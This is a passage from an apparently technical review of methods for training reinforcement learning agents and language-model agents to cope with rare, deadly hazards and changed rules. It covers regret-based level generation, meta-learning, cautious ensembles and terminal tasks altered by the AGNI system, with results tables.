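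Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied the idea to testing driverless cars, which seldom crash in normal traffic. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the few critical ones were not lost among them. The tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving while still giving unbiased estimates of the car's safety. To make the car safer, a designer would still have to use the resulting crashes in training.

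### Choosing levels by regret

Importance sampling requires the designer to identify the hazard in advance. Other methods search for levels where the agent does badly for any reason. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that rank levels by regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. Regret is zero on levels the agent plays perfectly and on impossible levels, because no other agent could do better. The best possible score is usually unknown, so each method has to estimate it.

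Prioritised level replay, or PLR, generates random levels and lets the agent play them. It then estimates each level's regret, for example as the agent's best score there so far minus the score it now predicts. If the best score is 10 and the agent predicts 2, the estimate is 8. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimates and alternates between replaying them and trying new random ones.

Replaying high-regret levels can make a rare hazard common in training without anyone having to specify the hazard. Suppose 10,000 random levels include ten with a certain hazard. If PLR keeps the 100 levels with the highest regret, including those ten, the hazard appears in a tenth of replayed episodes, 100 times its natural rate. Once the agent learns to handle the hazard, regret on those levels falls and other levels replace them. The agent might still only memorize those ten layouts.

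ACCEL reduces that danger by making small random changes to the stored levels, so the agent meets the same difficulty in many variants. PAIRED trains a level generator alongside two agents, a student and a rival. The generator's reward is the rival's score minus the student's, so it is 7 if the rival scores 10 and the student 3, and 0 if both fail. The generator therefore learns to build levels that can be solved, but not yet by the student. In theory, if the generator and student reach a point where neither can do better against the other, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the student can solve every solvable level. Mead and colleagues report that, in practice, trained generators tend to produce too little variety and usually do worse than replay.

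In games with an opponent, the difficulty may come from a particular combination of opponent and level. The opponent and level that are each hardest on average are not necessarily the hardest pair. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent.

Mead and colleagues tested regret-based methods on mazes with a key and a locked door. Very few random mazes require the key, because the agent can usually walk around the door. On test mazes that required it, PLR with the usual regret estimates performed extremely poorly. One problem is that those estimates depend on the agent doing well at least once. If the agent has never reached the goal, its best score is zero, and there appears to be nothing to learn from the level.

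Their own estimate is based instead on moments when things turned out worse than the agent expected, and it improved PLR substantially. They also trained a generator that builds each maze piece by piece as the agent explores, so the generator gets quicker feedback on each choice. This generator did best on the key mazes, and its lead grew when the training mazes went from 13 to 21 squares across, although training took about four times as long.

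Even the new estimate gives zero to any level that the agent has never solved, because it does not distinguish very hard levels from impossible ones. This is a problem for deadly hazards. If an agent survives a hazard 1% of the time, it has about a 90% chance of dying in all of its first ten attempts. The method would then treat the level as impossible and stop training on it.

### Levels built from an agent's own failures

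A generator can also use information about why an agent fails. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that search simulated houses for an object. A language model compares 15 successful searches with 15 failed ones and proposes a measurable feature that might explain the difference, such as the share of the route on which the target is out of sight. The researchers test each proposed feature on all the recorded searches and choose the one for which success rates differ most between searches with high and low values.

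The system then builds houses where that feature has the values the agent struggles with. It can move the target, change the starting point or generate a new layout. The agent tries each house five times, and the system keeps the houses where the agent succeeds two or three times. The agent learns little from houses it always solves, and houses it never solves yield no successful examples.

Zhang and colleagues compared one round of this with the same amount of training on random houses and on "hard-mined" houses, which were chosen only because the agent had often failed in them. The third agent, Gemini, received a worked example in its input instead of further training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

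| Agent | Before | Random | Hard-mined | Aimed at weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO, trained on similar houses | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 |
| Uni-NaVid, trained on scans of real buildings | 51.6 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 |

The evidence is strongest for DD-PPO, which had 1,550 test searches. Gemini had only 300, so the advantage over hard mining was about six searches and could easily be chance. All three agents showed an advantage, however, and for Uni-NaVid and Gemini it also held in scans of real buildings. DD-PPO also did slightly better after training on 668 houses of medium difficulty (85.4% success) than on all 4,215 houses that matched its weakness (84.4%).

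These failures were common, and they were harmless because the agent only failed to find the object. Rare hazards would be harder to diagnose this way. If a hazard appears in one episode in 1,000 and kills the agent every time, it takes about 15,000 episodes to collect 15 failures from it. Those failures would also be mixed in with failures from more common causes, so a sample of 15 might include none of them.

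*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system as a proof of concept. The system examines a map of the agent's path and moves furniture to make the next attempt harder, for instance by narrowing a passage. Yeo and colleagues did not train an agent on the new rooms or compare them with random ones, so it is not known whether the changes help training.

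### Hazards the generator cannot produce

All these methods depend on a generator that can produce the hazard. Importance sampling can raise a frequency of 0.001 to 0.1, but the agent still can't learn about a hazard missing from the simulator. Replay also has trouble with very rare hazards, because PLR can replay only levels that have already been generated. If a hazard appears on one level in a million, 100,000 random levels have only about a 10% chance of including it.

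A trained generator such as PAIRED's can search for rare arrangements, but only of parts its designer supplied. Its guarantee about solving every solvable level covers only levels the generator can describe. The system of Zhang and colleagues has a similar limit because its language model can only use a fixed list of measurements in its explanations, such as the number of rooms or the length of the route. If a robot kept slipping on wet floors and neither the list nor the simulator included water, the system could not identify the cause or build a house where the robot could practise on wet floors.

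However, the designer does not have to imagine every combination. A generator that includes Medusa, cockatrices and blindfolds can produce the situation that killed Boender's blindfolded hero even if nobody thought of it, and a search for high regret may find it. The generator is still limited to the parts and rules it was given. Yeo and colleagues report a system called OMNI-EPIC that loosens this limit by having a language model write new worlds, including their rewards, as program code. The range then extends to whatever worlds the language model can propose and program.

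How much the restriction matters depends on what people already know about the world. Krakens are rare in ordinary play, but a designer can find them in the NetHack wiki and build hundreds of levels around them to help prepare an agent. Before NetHack 5.0, the wiki could not have helped the designer build levels around a rule that first appeared in that version. The designer would have had to guess that something like it might come.

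## Experiments: meta-learning agents that adapt within a few tries

An agent may still handle a rule it was never trained on if it can learn the rule quickly after encountering it. Meta-learning aims directly at this ability, using a slow outer loop and a fast inner loop. The main methods differ in what the inner loop changes: the agent's weights, its memory or an explicit estimate of which world it is in.

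In a simple example, a room has two levers. One gives 1 point and the other gives nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one in a new world. The agent gets one practice pull and then a pull that counts. If it doesn't learn from the practice pull, it averages 0.5 on the second. The best possible average is 1, because either practice result shows which lever is good.

### Changing the weights

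Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for starting weights from which ordinary training makes fast progress. Their method, MAML, draws a batch of worlds and lets the agent play K episodes in each with the starting weights θ. For world i it then takes a gradient step, a small change of the weights in the direction that most improves the score:

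$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),$$

where L_i is minus the expected reward in world i and α is the step size. The agent plays again with the adapted weights θ′, and the outer loop uses the new results to change the starting weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

MAML computes the loss using the adapted agent but updates the parameters the agent had before adapting. It therefore has to calculate how the result of a gradient step depends on the starting parameters.

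The lever-puller has a single weight θ and pulls left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it pulls either lever half the time, and at θ = 3 it pulls left 95% of the time. Both starting points give an average reward of 0.5 before adaptation, so ordinary training favors neither. After its practice pull, the agent adapts with α = 12. It estimates the gradient by multiplying the reward minus 0.5 by the slope of the log-probability of the lever it pulled. From θ = 0, the weight moves to 3 if the left lever is good and to −3 if the right one is, whichever lever the agent tried. Its next pull is then correct 95% of the time. From θ = 3, the agent nearly always tries the left lever, and finding no reward there lowers θ only to about 2.7. Its average reward after adaptation is about 0.53. The outer loop therefore moves θ towards 0, where one practice pull improves the agent's choice the most.

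In a longer game, one death is a poor basis for a gradient step because following the simplest gradient estimate makes every action before the death less likely, including the sensible ones.

### Changing only the memory

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) keeps the agent's weights fixed after training. The agent is a recurrent network with a memory. At each step it receives the new observation, its last action, the reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The memory carries over between episodes in the same world and starts empty in each new world. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes in a world. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this objective also rewards early exploration.

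In the lever room, the trained network might pull left and get nothing. Its memory now records that the left lever was empty, so it pulls right. The outer loop strengthened this response because, in training, switching after an empty pull always earned 1 point and staying always earned 0. The second pull is correct every time, without any change to the weights.

MAML's agent follows a learning rule that its designer chose, while the recurrent network follows one that training produced. The learned rule is faster because it exploits the fact that exactly one lever gives a reward in each training world, but it can fail in worlds where this regularity doesn't hold. Suppose the good lever in a new world gives a reward only four times in five. A network that had learned to switch levers after every unrewarded pull would soon switch away from the good one. The MAML agent at θ = 3 would hardly react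 to one unrewarded pull and would still choose the good lever 94% of the time.

Duan and colleagues tested their method on bandits with random payout probabilities. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, the network averaged 83.5 points, compared with 82.8 for Gittins indices, a near-optimal method designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random pulling. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 and Gittins indices 463.7. The same kind of network matched Gittins indices when it was trained to copy that method's choices, so the lower score was due to the outer loop's training rather than the size of the memory.

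They also trained an agent on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on new ones. The table gives the average number of steps to the target in successful episodes.

| Episode in the same maze | Small mazes | Larger mazes than in training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| Second | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| Fifth | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The agent clearly used what it had learned in the first episode, even in mazes larger than any it had trained on. It did not improve after the second episode, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These results come from the best of several training runs, which varied widely.

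### Estimating which world it is

A designer can also split the problem between two networks. In *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) first train a policy that receives the true value of whatever differs between worlds, such as the strength of gravity. They then train a second network to estimate that value from the last few steps. In the lever room, the policy would learn to pull whichever lever its input identifies as good, and the estimator would infer which lever that is from the practice pull. PEARL and VariBAD, well-known methods of this kind, do not need the true values because they learn their own compact description of each world.

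Budhraja and colleagues measured the combined agent's shortfall against an agent given the true environment parameters, in the worst of the test worlds. In a lunar landing game with altered sideways gravity, the shortfall was 24% with a recurrent estimator and 93% with a small network given only the last few steps. Across all their tasks, the shortfall with recurrent estimators averaged 42%.

This split has a drawback when the agent must take extra actions to gather information. The policy never learns to take them, just as an agent that copies an expert who knows which bridge is safe never learns to throw the test stone. The estimator can then use only the evidence that turns up along the way. A policy can learn to test if it receives a measure of the estimate's uncertainty and is trained under that uncertainty.

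### Remembering a single event

The recurrent agents above lose everything they have learned about a world when the next one begins. If the world comes back, they have to explore it again. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, added an episodic memory, a store of separate past events. At the end of each task the agent saves the contents of its working memory together with a cue, such as a picture that identified the task. When it sees a similar cue later, it retrieves the closest match and adds it back into working memory:

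$$c_t = i_t \circ c_{\text{in}} + f_t \circ c_{t-1} + r_t \circ c_{\text{ep}}.$$

Here c_t is the new working memory, c_in the incoming information, c_(t−1) the previous working memory and c_ep the retrieved one. The gates i, f and r are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of c_in, c_(t−1) and c_ep goes into c_t, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The agent learns to set the gates during training. The retrieved memory has the same format as the current one, so the network can use it without converting it.

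Ritter and colleagues tested the agent on a bandit with ten levers, one of which gave a point 90% of the time and the others 10%. A player who knows the good lever can expect 9 points from ten pulls, and one who pulls at random can expect 1.8. Each bandit was identified by a handwritten character, drawn differently each time. The researchers regularly reshuffled which character went with which lever, so the agent could not store the answers in its weights.

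On the first meeting with a character, the agent did about as well as standard bandit algorithms. On the second, it lost much less, and it kept improving with further meetings. The weights were frozen during the test, so the improvement came from the stored memories. The same agent without the memory store did not improve.

This is a direct way to use a singleton, because a single event creates an entry that the agent can act on at the next meeting, without the thousands of repetitions that gradient training needs. But the cue has to identify the right thing, which in NetHack would have to be the look of a monster rather than of a room. A close match can also mislead, as with Medusa and the floating eye. The bandits also contained nothing deadly, so the agent always survived to save what it had learned.

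### Alchemy, where two strong agents failed

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game whose worlds share a richer structure than bandits, where there is little to learn except which lever is best. In each round the player has sixty seconds, three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and therefore its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The set of rules for these changes, called a chemistry, stays the same for the ten rounds of an episode and changes in the next. All 167,424 chemistries share some regularities. For example, potions come in three pairs with opposite effects. If red makes stones larger, green makes them smaller, so a player who knows about the pairs learns about two potions from one dip.

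Wang and colleagues wrote the generator, so they could program an "ideal observer" that starts with every possible chemistry and rules out those that conflict with what it sees. They compared it with two strong reinforcement learning agents, VMPO and IMPALA, both with memory that lasted the whole episode.

| Player | Average points per episode |
|---|---|
| Program told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
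| VMPO, 3D game | 156.2 |
| VMPO, simplified game | 155.4 |
| Random potions until a stone is worth 15 | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D game | 140.2 |

A player who starts without knowing the chemistry can still score within about 4 points of one who knows it. After more than four million training episodes, VMPO's score was about 8% of the way from that of random dipping to that of the ideal observer. It scored no better after a billion episodes on a simplified version that listed the stones and potions as symbols and required no movement. Difficulty with perception or movement in the 3D world therefore can't explain the failure.

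An ideal observer could have worked out the chemistry from the agent's own dips, yet the agent used as many potions in the tenth round as in the first. A model that ignores the opposite pairs also fitted its choices better than one that uses them. When Wang and colleagues added the true chemistry to the agent's input in the simplified game, its score rose nearly to the ideal observer's. Adding only a list of the chemistries still possible helped almost as much. So the agent could use knowledge of the chemistry but did not work it out from experience.

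In the simplified game, Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by also training the agent to report how many stones and potions of each type were present. Its score then approached the ideal observer's with no help at test time. Chan and colleagues had found that a similar extra objective, reconstructing what the agent saw, improved the agent's handling of rare objects. The original failure is therefore good evidence that training on reward alone can leave an agent with a crude strategy even when a much better one exists, but weak evidence that such agents are unable to learn the structure.

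### The Adaptive Agent

Two years later DeepMind, the laboratory behind Alchemy, achieved fast adaptation in a much larger space of worlds. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in 3D worlds with goals such as holding a black cube, which may not exist at first. Rules determine which objects disappear and appear when, for instance, two objects come close together, and the generator can hide some or all of these rules from the agent. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible, and the main training pool held 25 billion.

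AdA learns like RL², with a transformer as its memory. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. It got one to six attempts at each task in training and up to 13 in tests.

Some rules are dead ends that turn a needed object into a useless one, which can make the goal unreachable for the rest of the attempt. In one test task, the right pair of objects produces the black cube and the wrong pair disappears. AdA tries combinations in the first attempts and finds either the solution or the dead end. In later attempts it chooses the right pair and gets faster. After eight attempts, it scored close to a version given extra training on the test tasks.

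AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks, then played every test task with a fixed number of attempts between one and eight. AdA improved at least as steeply as the people on most tasks, especially over the first few attempts. The people reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison of learning speed is more reliable than the comparison of skill. AdA failed a few tasks that people solved. One of these requires using one object as a tool to move another, a situation extremely rare in the training worlds.

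Bauer and colleagues tested the agent's design and training by changing one component at a time. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network use information from specific past moments, recovered most of the lost performance. Choosing tasks at random gave much worse results than choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, and prioritised level replay, the regret-based method, worked best. Reducing the pool from 25 billion tasks to 200 million lowered scores, especially on tasks where the agent was weakest. A large network did worse than one about a tenth of its size when trained from scratch, but outperformed it after first spending four billion frames learning from a smaller trained agent. These comparisons used one training run each, because results differed little between runs.

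The number of attempts in training also limited how long agents kept improving. Agents trained with at most six attempts stopped improving after about 13. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour of play.

Alchemy inspired AdA's hidden rules, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that scale and a good choice of tasks solved the problem on which VMPO failed. For example, many of AdA's tasks show the agent some of the rules, which Alchemy never does.

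### Copying a learning algorithm

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to get an adaptive agent without an outer loop of trial and error. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on thousands of separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. A transformer then learned to predict the next action in these records from the history before it:

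$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where n counts the tasks, h is the history of observations, actions and rewards, o the current observation and a the action that the original algorithm took. The player in the records keeps improving. To predict its next action well, the transformer has to predict a slightly better policy than the one in the history. In a new task it applies this to its own history, and so it improves with its weights fixed.

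In one test the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room. There are 6,561 possible pairs of positions, and fewer than about 2,000 had appeared in the records. The transformer learned to solve mostly unseen pairs almost perfectly, and in fewer steps than the algorithm it had copied. A transformer that learned only from expert play generally failed to explore. Near-optimal learning required a history of two to four episodes, because shorter histories don't show improvement between episodes.

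Later work extended this approach to many kinds of task at once. *Vintix* (2025) used data from 87 tasks and found early signs of self-correction, mainly on its training tasks. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on 209 tasks from ten fields, including robot hands, driving and the heating of buildings, and held back 46 tasks for testing. The model sees a shuffled sample of experience from a task and learns to predict what a skilled demonstrator would do next, instead of copying whole learning histories.

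With 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in its input, the model scored 102% on unseen driving tasks and 100% on one set of control problems, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert. It scored 92% and 78% on two sets of building and energy tasks. These are some of the strongest results for new tasks across many fields, but they measure how well the model follows an example, and an agent that meets a hazard alone has no example to follow. Polubarov and colleagues describe the model's choices as approximate posterior sampling, another name for the Thompson sampling that does badly at the two bridges.

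### Learning to learn, or recognising the task

An agent can do well after a few attempts either because it has learned a general way to learn or because the new task matches, or nearly matches, a training task that it can identify from a few observations. On the Bayesian account, these are the same process with a wider or narrower set of possible worlds. In practice, the two kinds of agent perform differently on tasks outside the training distribution.

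Some agents clearly recognise tasks from their training. Polubarov and colleagues' model started each of its 209 training tasks with no information about which task it faced. From the first episode, it played almost as well as the demonstrator in four of the ten fields, so it had little left to learn there.

Laskin and colleagues trained agents on ten-lever bandits where the good levers were odd-numbered 95% of the time, then tested them on bandits where the good levers were even-numbered 95% of the time. A transformer trained to copy a learning algorithm did nearly as well as the algorithm itself. RL² learned well on bandits like those in training but much less well on the reversed ones. This makes sense because the copied algorithm treats every lever alike, whereas RL² is trained to maximise reward and gains by favouring odd levers during training. However, the copied algorithm wastes pulls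 on even levers when the odd ones are better. Bandits are also very simple environments, and the test changed only how often the good levers were odd or even.

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, on new combinations of mechanisms and, separately, on a new rule. In the first test, the network trained on a grid with one mechanism at a time and then had to predict what happens when two operate together. It was right 31.6% of the time with no experience of the new world in its input, and 69.3% of the time with 256 observed steps from that world and no change to its weights. In the second test, in another environment where the strength of a force took new values, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 32.9%.

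The new rule was a gate that blocks sideways movement. Experience again raised overall accuracy, but accuracy fell on the moves that the gate should have stopped. The model often predicted that the agent would pass straight through. If the gate had been lethal, an agent planning with this model would have walked into it, and the model's average accuracy would not have shown the problem.

These results suggest that current agents search among combinations of parts they already know, which is more than matching a list of training tasks. This explains how AdA can solve new puzzles built from familiar kinds of rule, and why it failed when it needed a tool. Few-shot adaptation should therefore help a good deal with a new arrangement of known hazards. The evidence that it helps with an unknown rule is much weaker, and the most encouraging result is still the reversed bandit.

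More varied training gives an agent a wider set of parts to draw on. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this with a very different agent, one that designs machine learning algorithms. Its instructions worked better when they were tuned on a wider range of generated tasks, even in fields left out of the tuning.

An agent trained on varied tasks can still fail to adapt if one response is nearly always right. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses an agent that has two actions and a signal that indicates the correct one. If the training tasks are balanced enough, a standard algorithm provably learns to follow the signal. If one action is correct too often, the agent develops a fixed preference for it and does badly when the balance changes. Rare hazards create this imbalance, which is another reason for designers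 to make them common in training.

### When the first example is fatal

If the wrong lever kills the agent, the room is like the two bridges without a test stone. After a fatal pull, MAML cannot take its gradient step and the recurrent network cannot switch levers. If nothing distinguishes the levers, meta-training cannot raise the chance of surviving the first pull above one half.

AdA's results agree with this. With only one attempt at a task, it scored the same as an agent trained only on single attempts, so its practice at learning across attempts neither helped nor hurt. Dead ends in its worlds also do limited damage, because an agent with six attempts that ruins the first loses at most about a sixth of its possible reward and keeps what it learned. This kind of training teaches an agent to experiment boldly, which is the wrong habit where death is permanent. However, AdA's input includes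 the number of attempts remaining, so in principle the same network can learn to be bold with six attempts and careful with one.

This problem is worse when a transformer is trained to copy a learning algorithm. An ordinary algorithm learns about a deadly hazard by dying from it many times, so its records contain many such deaths. A transformer that copies those records still learns about the hazard by dying, though it may need fewer deaths.

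Demonstrations avoid the problem by letting the agent watch someone else deal with the hazard, but they require someone who has already survived it. When an expert played AdA's first attempt, AdA did better on every later attempt than it did without help, though not as well as the expert.

An agent can also benefit from keeping its memory after it dies, if the designer allows it. An agent that learns from one example could then avoid dying from the same hazard twice. But when there are many rare hazards, the agent still meets new ones after thousands of episodes, and for those it needs precautions that work before it knows what it is facing.

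## Experiments: unfamiliar hazards and changed rules

An agent can take precautions against a danger it has never met only if something about the situation gives it a reason to be careful. Several research groups have tested whether agents notice such reasons. They train an agent under one set of conditions, then move a danger, add one or change a rule in the test. The experiments differ widely in how new the danger is to the agent.

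### Known lava in new places

In the mildest experiments, the hazard stays the same and only its location changes. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, built five-by-five grids with walls, one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, stepping into the lava loses 1, and either ends the episode. An agent that reaches neither within fifty steps gets 0. In the harder version of the task, the agent sees only the squares around it and uncovers the map as it moves. The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 grids, gave them one attempt at each new grid, and counted deaths separately from other failures because running out of time is harmless.

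The standard agent estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Even after nearly perfect play on 1,000 training grids, it walked into the lava on some new ones. This happened less than about one time in ten, but these agents had practised for a million episodes and had plenty of experience of lava.

Two simple changes reduced the deaths but did not eliminate them. The first was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates. Suppose one network wrongly values a step into lava at 1 while the other eight value it at −0.5. The average is −0.33, so the agent takes any safe step with a higher value. An agent using only the mistaken network would have stepped into the lava. The second change was to add a classifier, trained on the agent's own past accidents, that predicts whether an action will be catastrophic. If the predicted probability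 is above 50%, the agent checks its next-best action instead, and the episode ends if every action is above the threshold. Both changes helped even with very few training grids.

Ensembles helped less in CoinRun. The Oxford group OATML (2019) reports that averaging five agents did not significantly reduce deaths. A jump into lava takes about five steps, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. The group suspects that averaging made successive actions inconsistent, which is harmless on a grid but dangerous for an agent with momentum. Disagreement among the five agents did help to predict a death one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels, but by then a jumping agent is already falling. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead.

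### Caution from disagreement

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested agents in situations for which they had never received any reward. In training, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, asking for help, always earns 0.25. In the test, the picture shows a piece of clothing or a letter. Asking for help is now the sensible choice, but the agent knows its actions only by number, and nobody has told it that one of them is safe.

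An ordinary agent asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. It has an estimate for each of the ten digits, and it chooses a digit instead of help if even one of those estimates is above 0.25.

The cautious agent learns from many networks, all trained on the same digits from different random starting points. Their reward estimates match for digits and for asking for help, which earns 0.25, but differ for a boot. Suppose four networks estimate the reward for calling the boot a 3 at 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.4, which is more than 0.25, so an agent that uses the average says 3. An agent that uses the lowest estimate compares 0 with 0.25 and asks for help. The algorithm repeatedly draws N networks and improves the policy on the k networks under which it does worst. With N = 20, the agent is very cautious when k = 1 and not cautious at all when k = 20.

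At 1 of 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. The letters it didn't ask about usually looked like digits, such as o or s. It asked about only 2% of new pictures of digits, so it was cautious mainly with unfamiliar kinds of picture.

These figures come from planning for one picture at a time. When the agent had to find a single policy for all the new pictures, it asked on only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. The network that is most pessimistic on average over thousands of pictures may not be pessimistic about a given picture.

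The agents could also learn that the safe action depends on the situation. In one variant, a signal in the input showed whether help was available, and asking for help when it was unavailable was the worst possible choice. The cautious agents asked about clothing much more often when the signal was on and never when it was off.

The networks became cautious only with enough ordinary experience. When rewards were slightly noisy and the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, about 600 pictures, even the most cautious setting had no effect, because they had not yet learned that asking for help reliably gives a small reward. With 10% of the digits, they were cautious again, and more so than with the full set.

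In the last test, which is closer to a game, a car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses points equal to twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in the test they also appear on the road. Suppose 3 of 20 networks predict that an obstacle on the road is as bad as one in a ditch, and the others predict no penalty. The average predicted score for hitting it is then 3 − 0.15 × 6 = 2.1 at speed 3 and 0.7 at speed 1, so an agent that uses the average drives on at full speed. The three pessimistic networks predict −3 at speed 3 and −1 at speed 1. In the experiment, the cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, while the ordinary ones almost always drove at full speed.

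This is the best evidence here that an agent can work out for itself when to be careful, though the worlds tested were very small. Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions move it around the new world and is unsure only about rewards. In an unfamiliar dungeon, an agent is usually unsure about both. The method also needs at least some of the networks to predict a bad outcome, and their predictions would not differ for a trap door that looks like ordinary floor.

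### When a working strategy stops working

A changed rule can also defeat an agent that has no reason to expect the change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this with language models that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Its system, AGNI, starts from a task that a model has solved, looks for something the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changes the computer so that this is no longer true. The instructions and the grading stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. AGNI keeps an altered task only if the old reference solution fails, a new one works, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts.

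The table shows the success rates of seven models on the first of three sets of tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 |

The average fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On the other two sets it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The size of these drops depends on which changes AGNI kept, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary software updates would make these models fail.

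Skill on the original tasks predicted adaptation, but not reliably. The four models in the table that did best on the original tasks also did best on the altered ones. However, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks and lost to it by 12 on the altered ones, and GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 also reversed order.

In most failed attempts, the agent had noticed that something had changed. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' work. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised a change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated the command that had just failed. Reasoning for longer between commands helped some models but not all. GPT-5.4-mini's score on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning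 setting to 61.9% at its highest, whereas Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting.

In one task the agent had to count error messages in log files that AGNI had stored in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search returned zero matches without signaling a problem. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, looked at the raw bytes and decoded the files. In a run of GPT-5.5, the model also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and wrongly reported that there were no errors.

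When the researchers added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. An agent given an accurate warning, such as a list of what is new in a game's latest version, would therefore avoid much of the loss. The remaining 28% comes from tasks that were harder even for a model that knew what had changed.

### Training on altered tasks

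Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 tasks, varying the share that were altered. They tested it on tasks it had not seen.

| Training | Original tasks, % solved | Altered tasks, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| Half ordinary, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| The same tasks in both versions | 59.8 | 29.5 |
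| As above, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 |

Ordinary training mostly taught the model to solve tasks when nothing had changed. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones more than doubled its success on altered tasks, with almost no loss elsewhere. In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for particular patterns of these labels raised success by less than a percentage point at best, and one of these rewards lowered success on altered tasks to 25.1%.

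The same system generated the altered tasks for training and testing, so the gain may partly reflect familiarity with the kinds of change it tends to make. On a second set of tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 2.7% to 5.0%. A different training method, ECHO, also improved performance on altered tasks, reaching 26.3% after practice on ordinary tasks alone.

An agent in a terminal can usually try again after a command fails. The agents that adapted better took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on the originals, which they could not have done if the first failed command had ended the run.

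### A guard against hazards it was not trained on

For dangers that allow no second try, a designer can add a separate model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained such a model for robots on pictures of scenes, each paired with a proposed action and its consequence. To test it on hazards outside their own collection, they asked GPT-5 to invent some without showing it any of the training material, and kept two. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. In the other, an object stands in the path of a door the robot is pushing.

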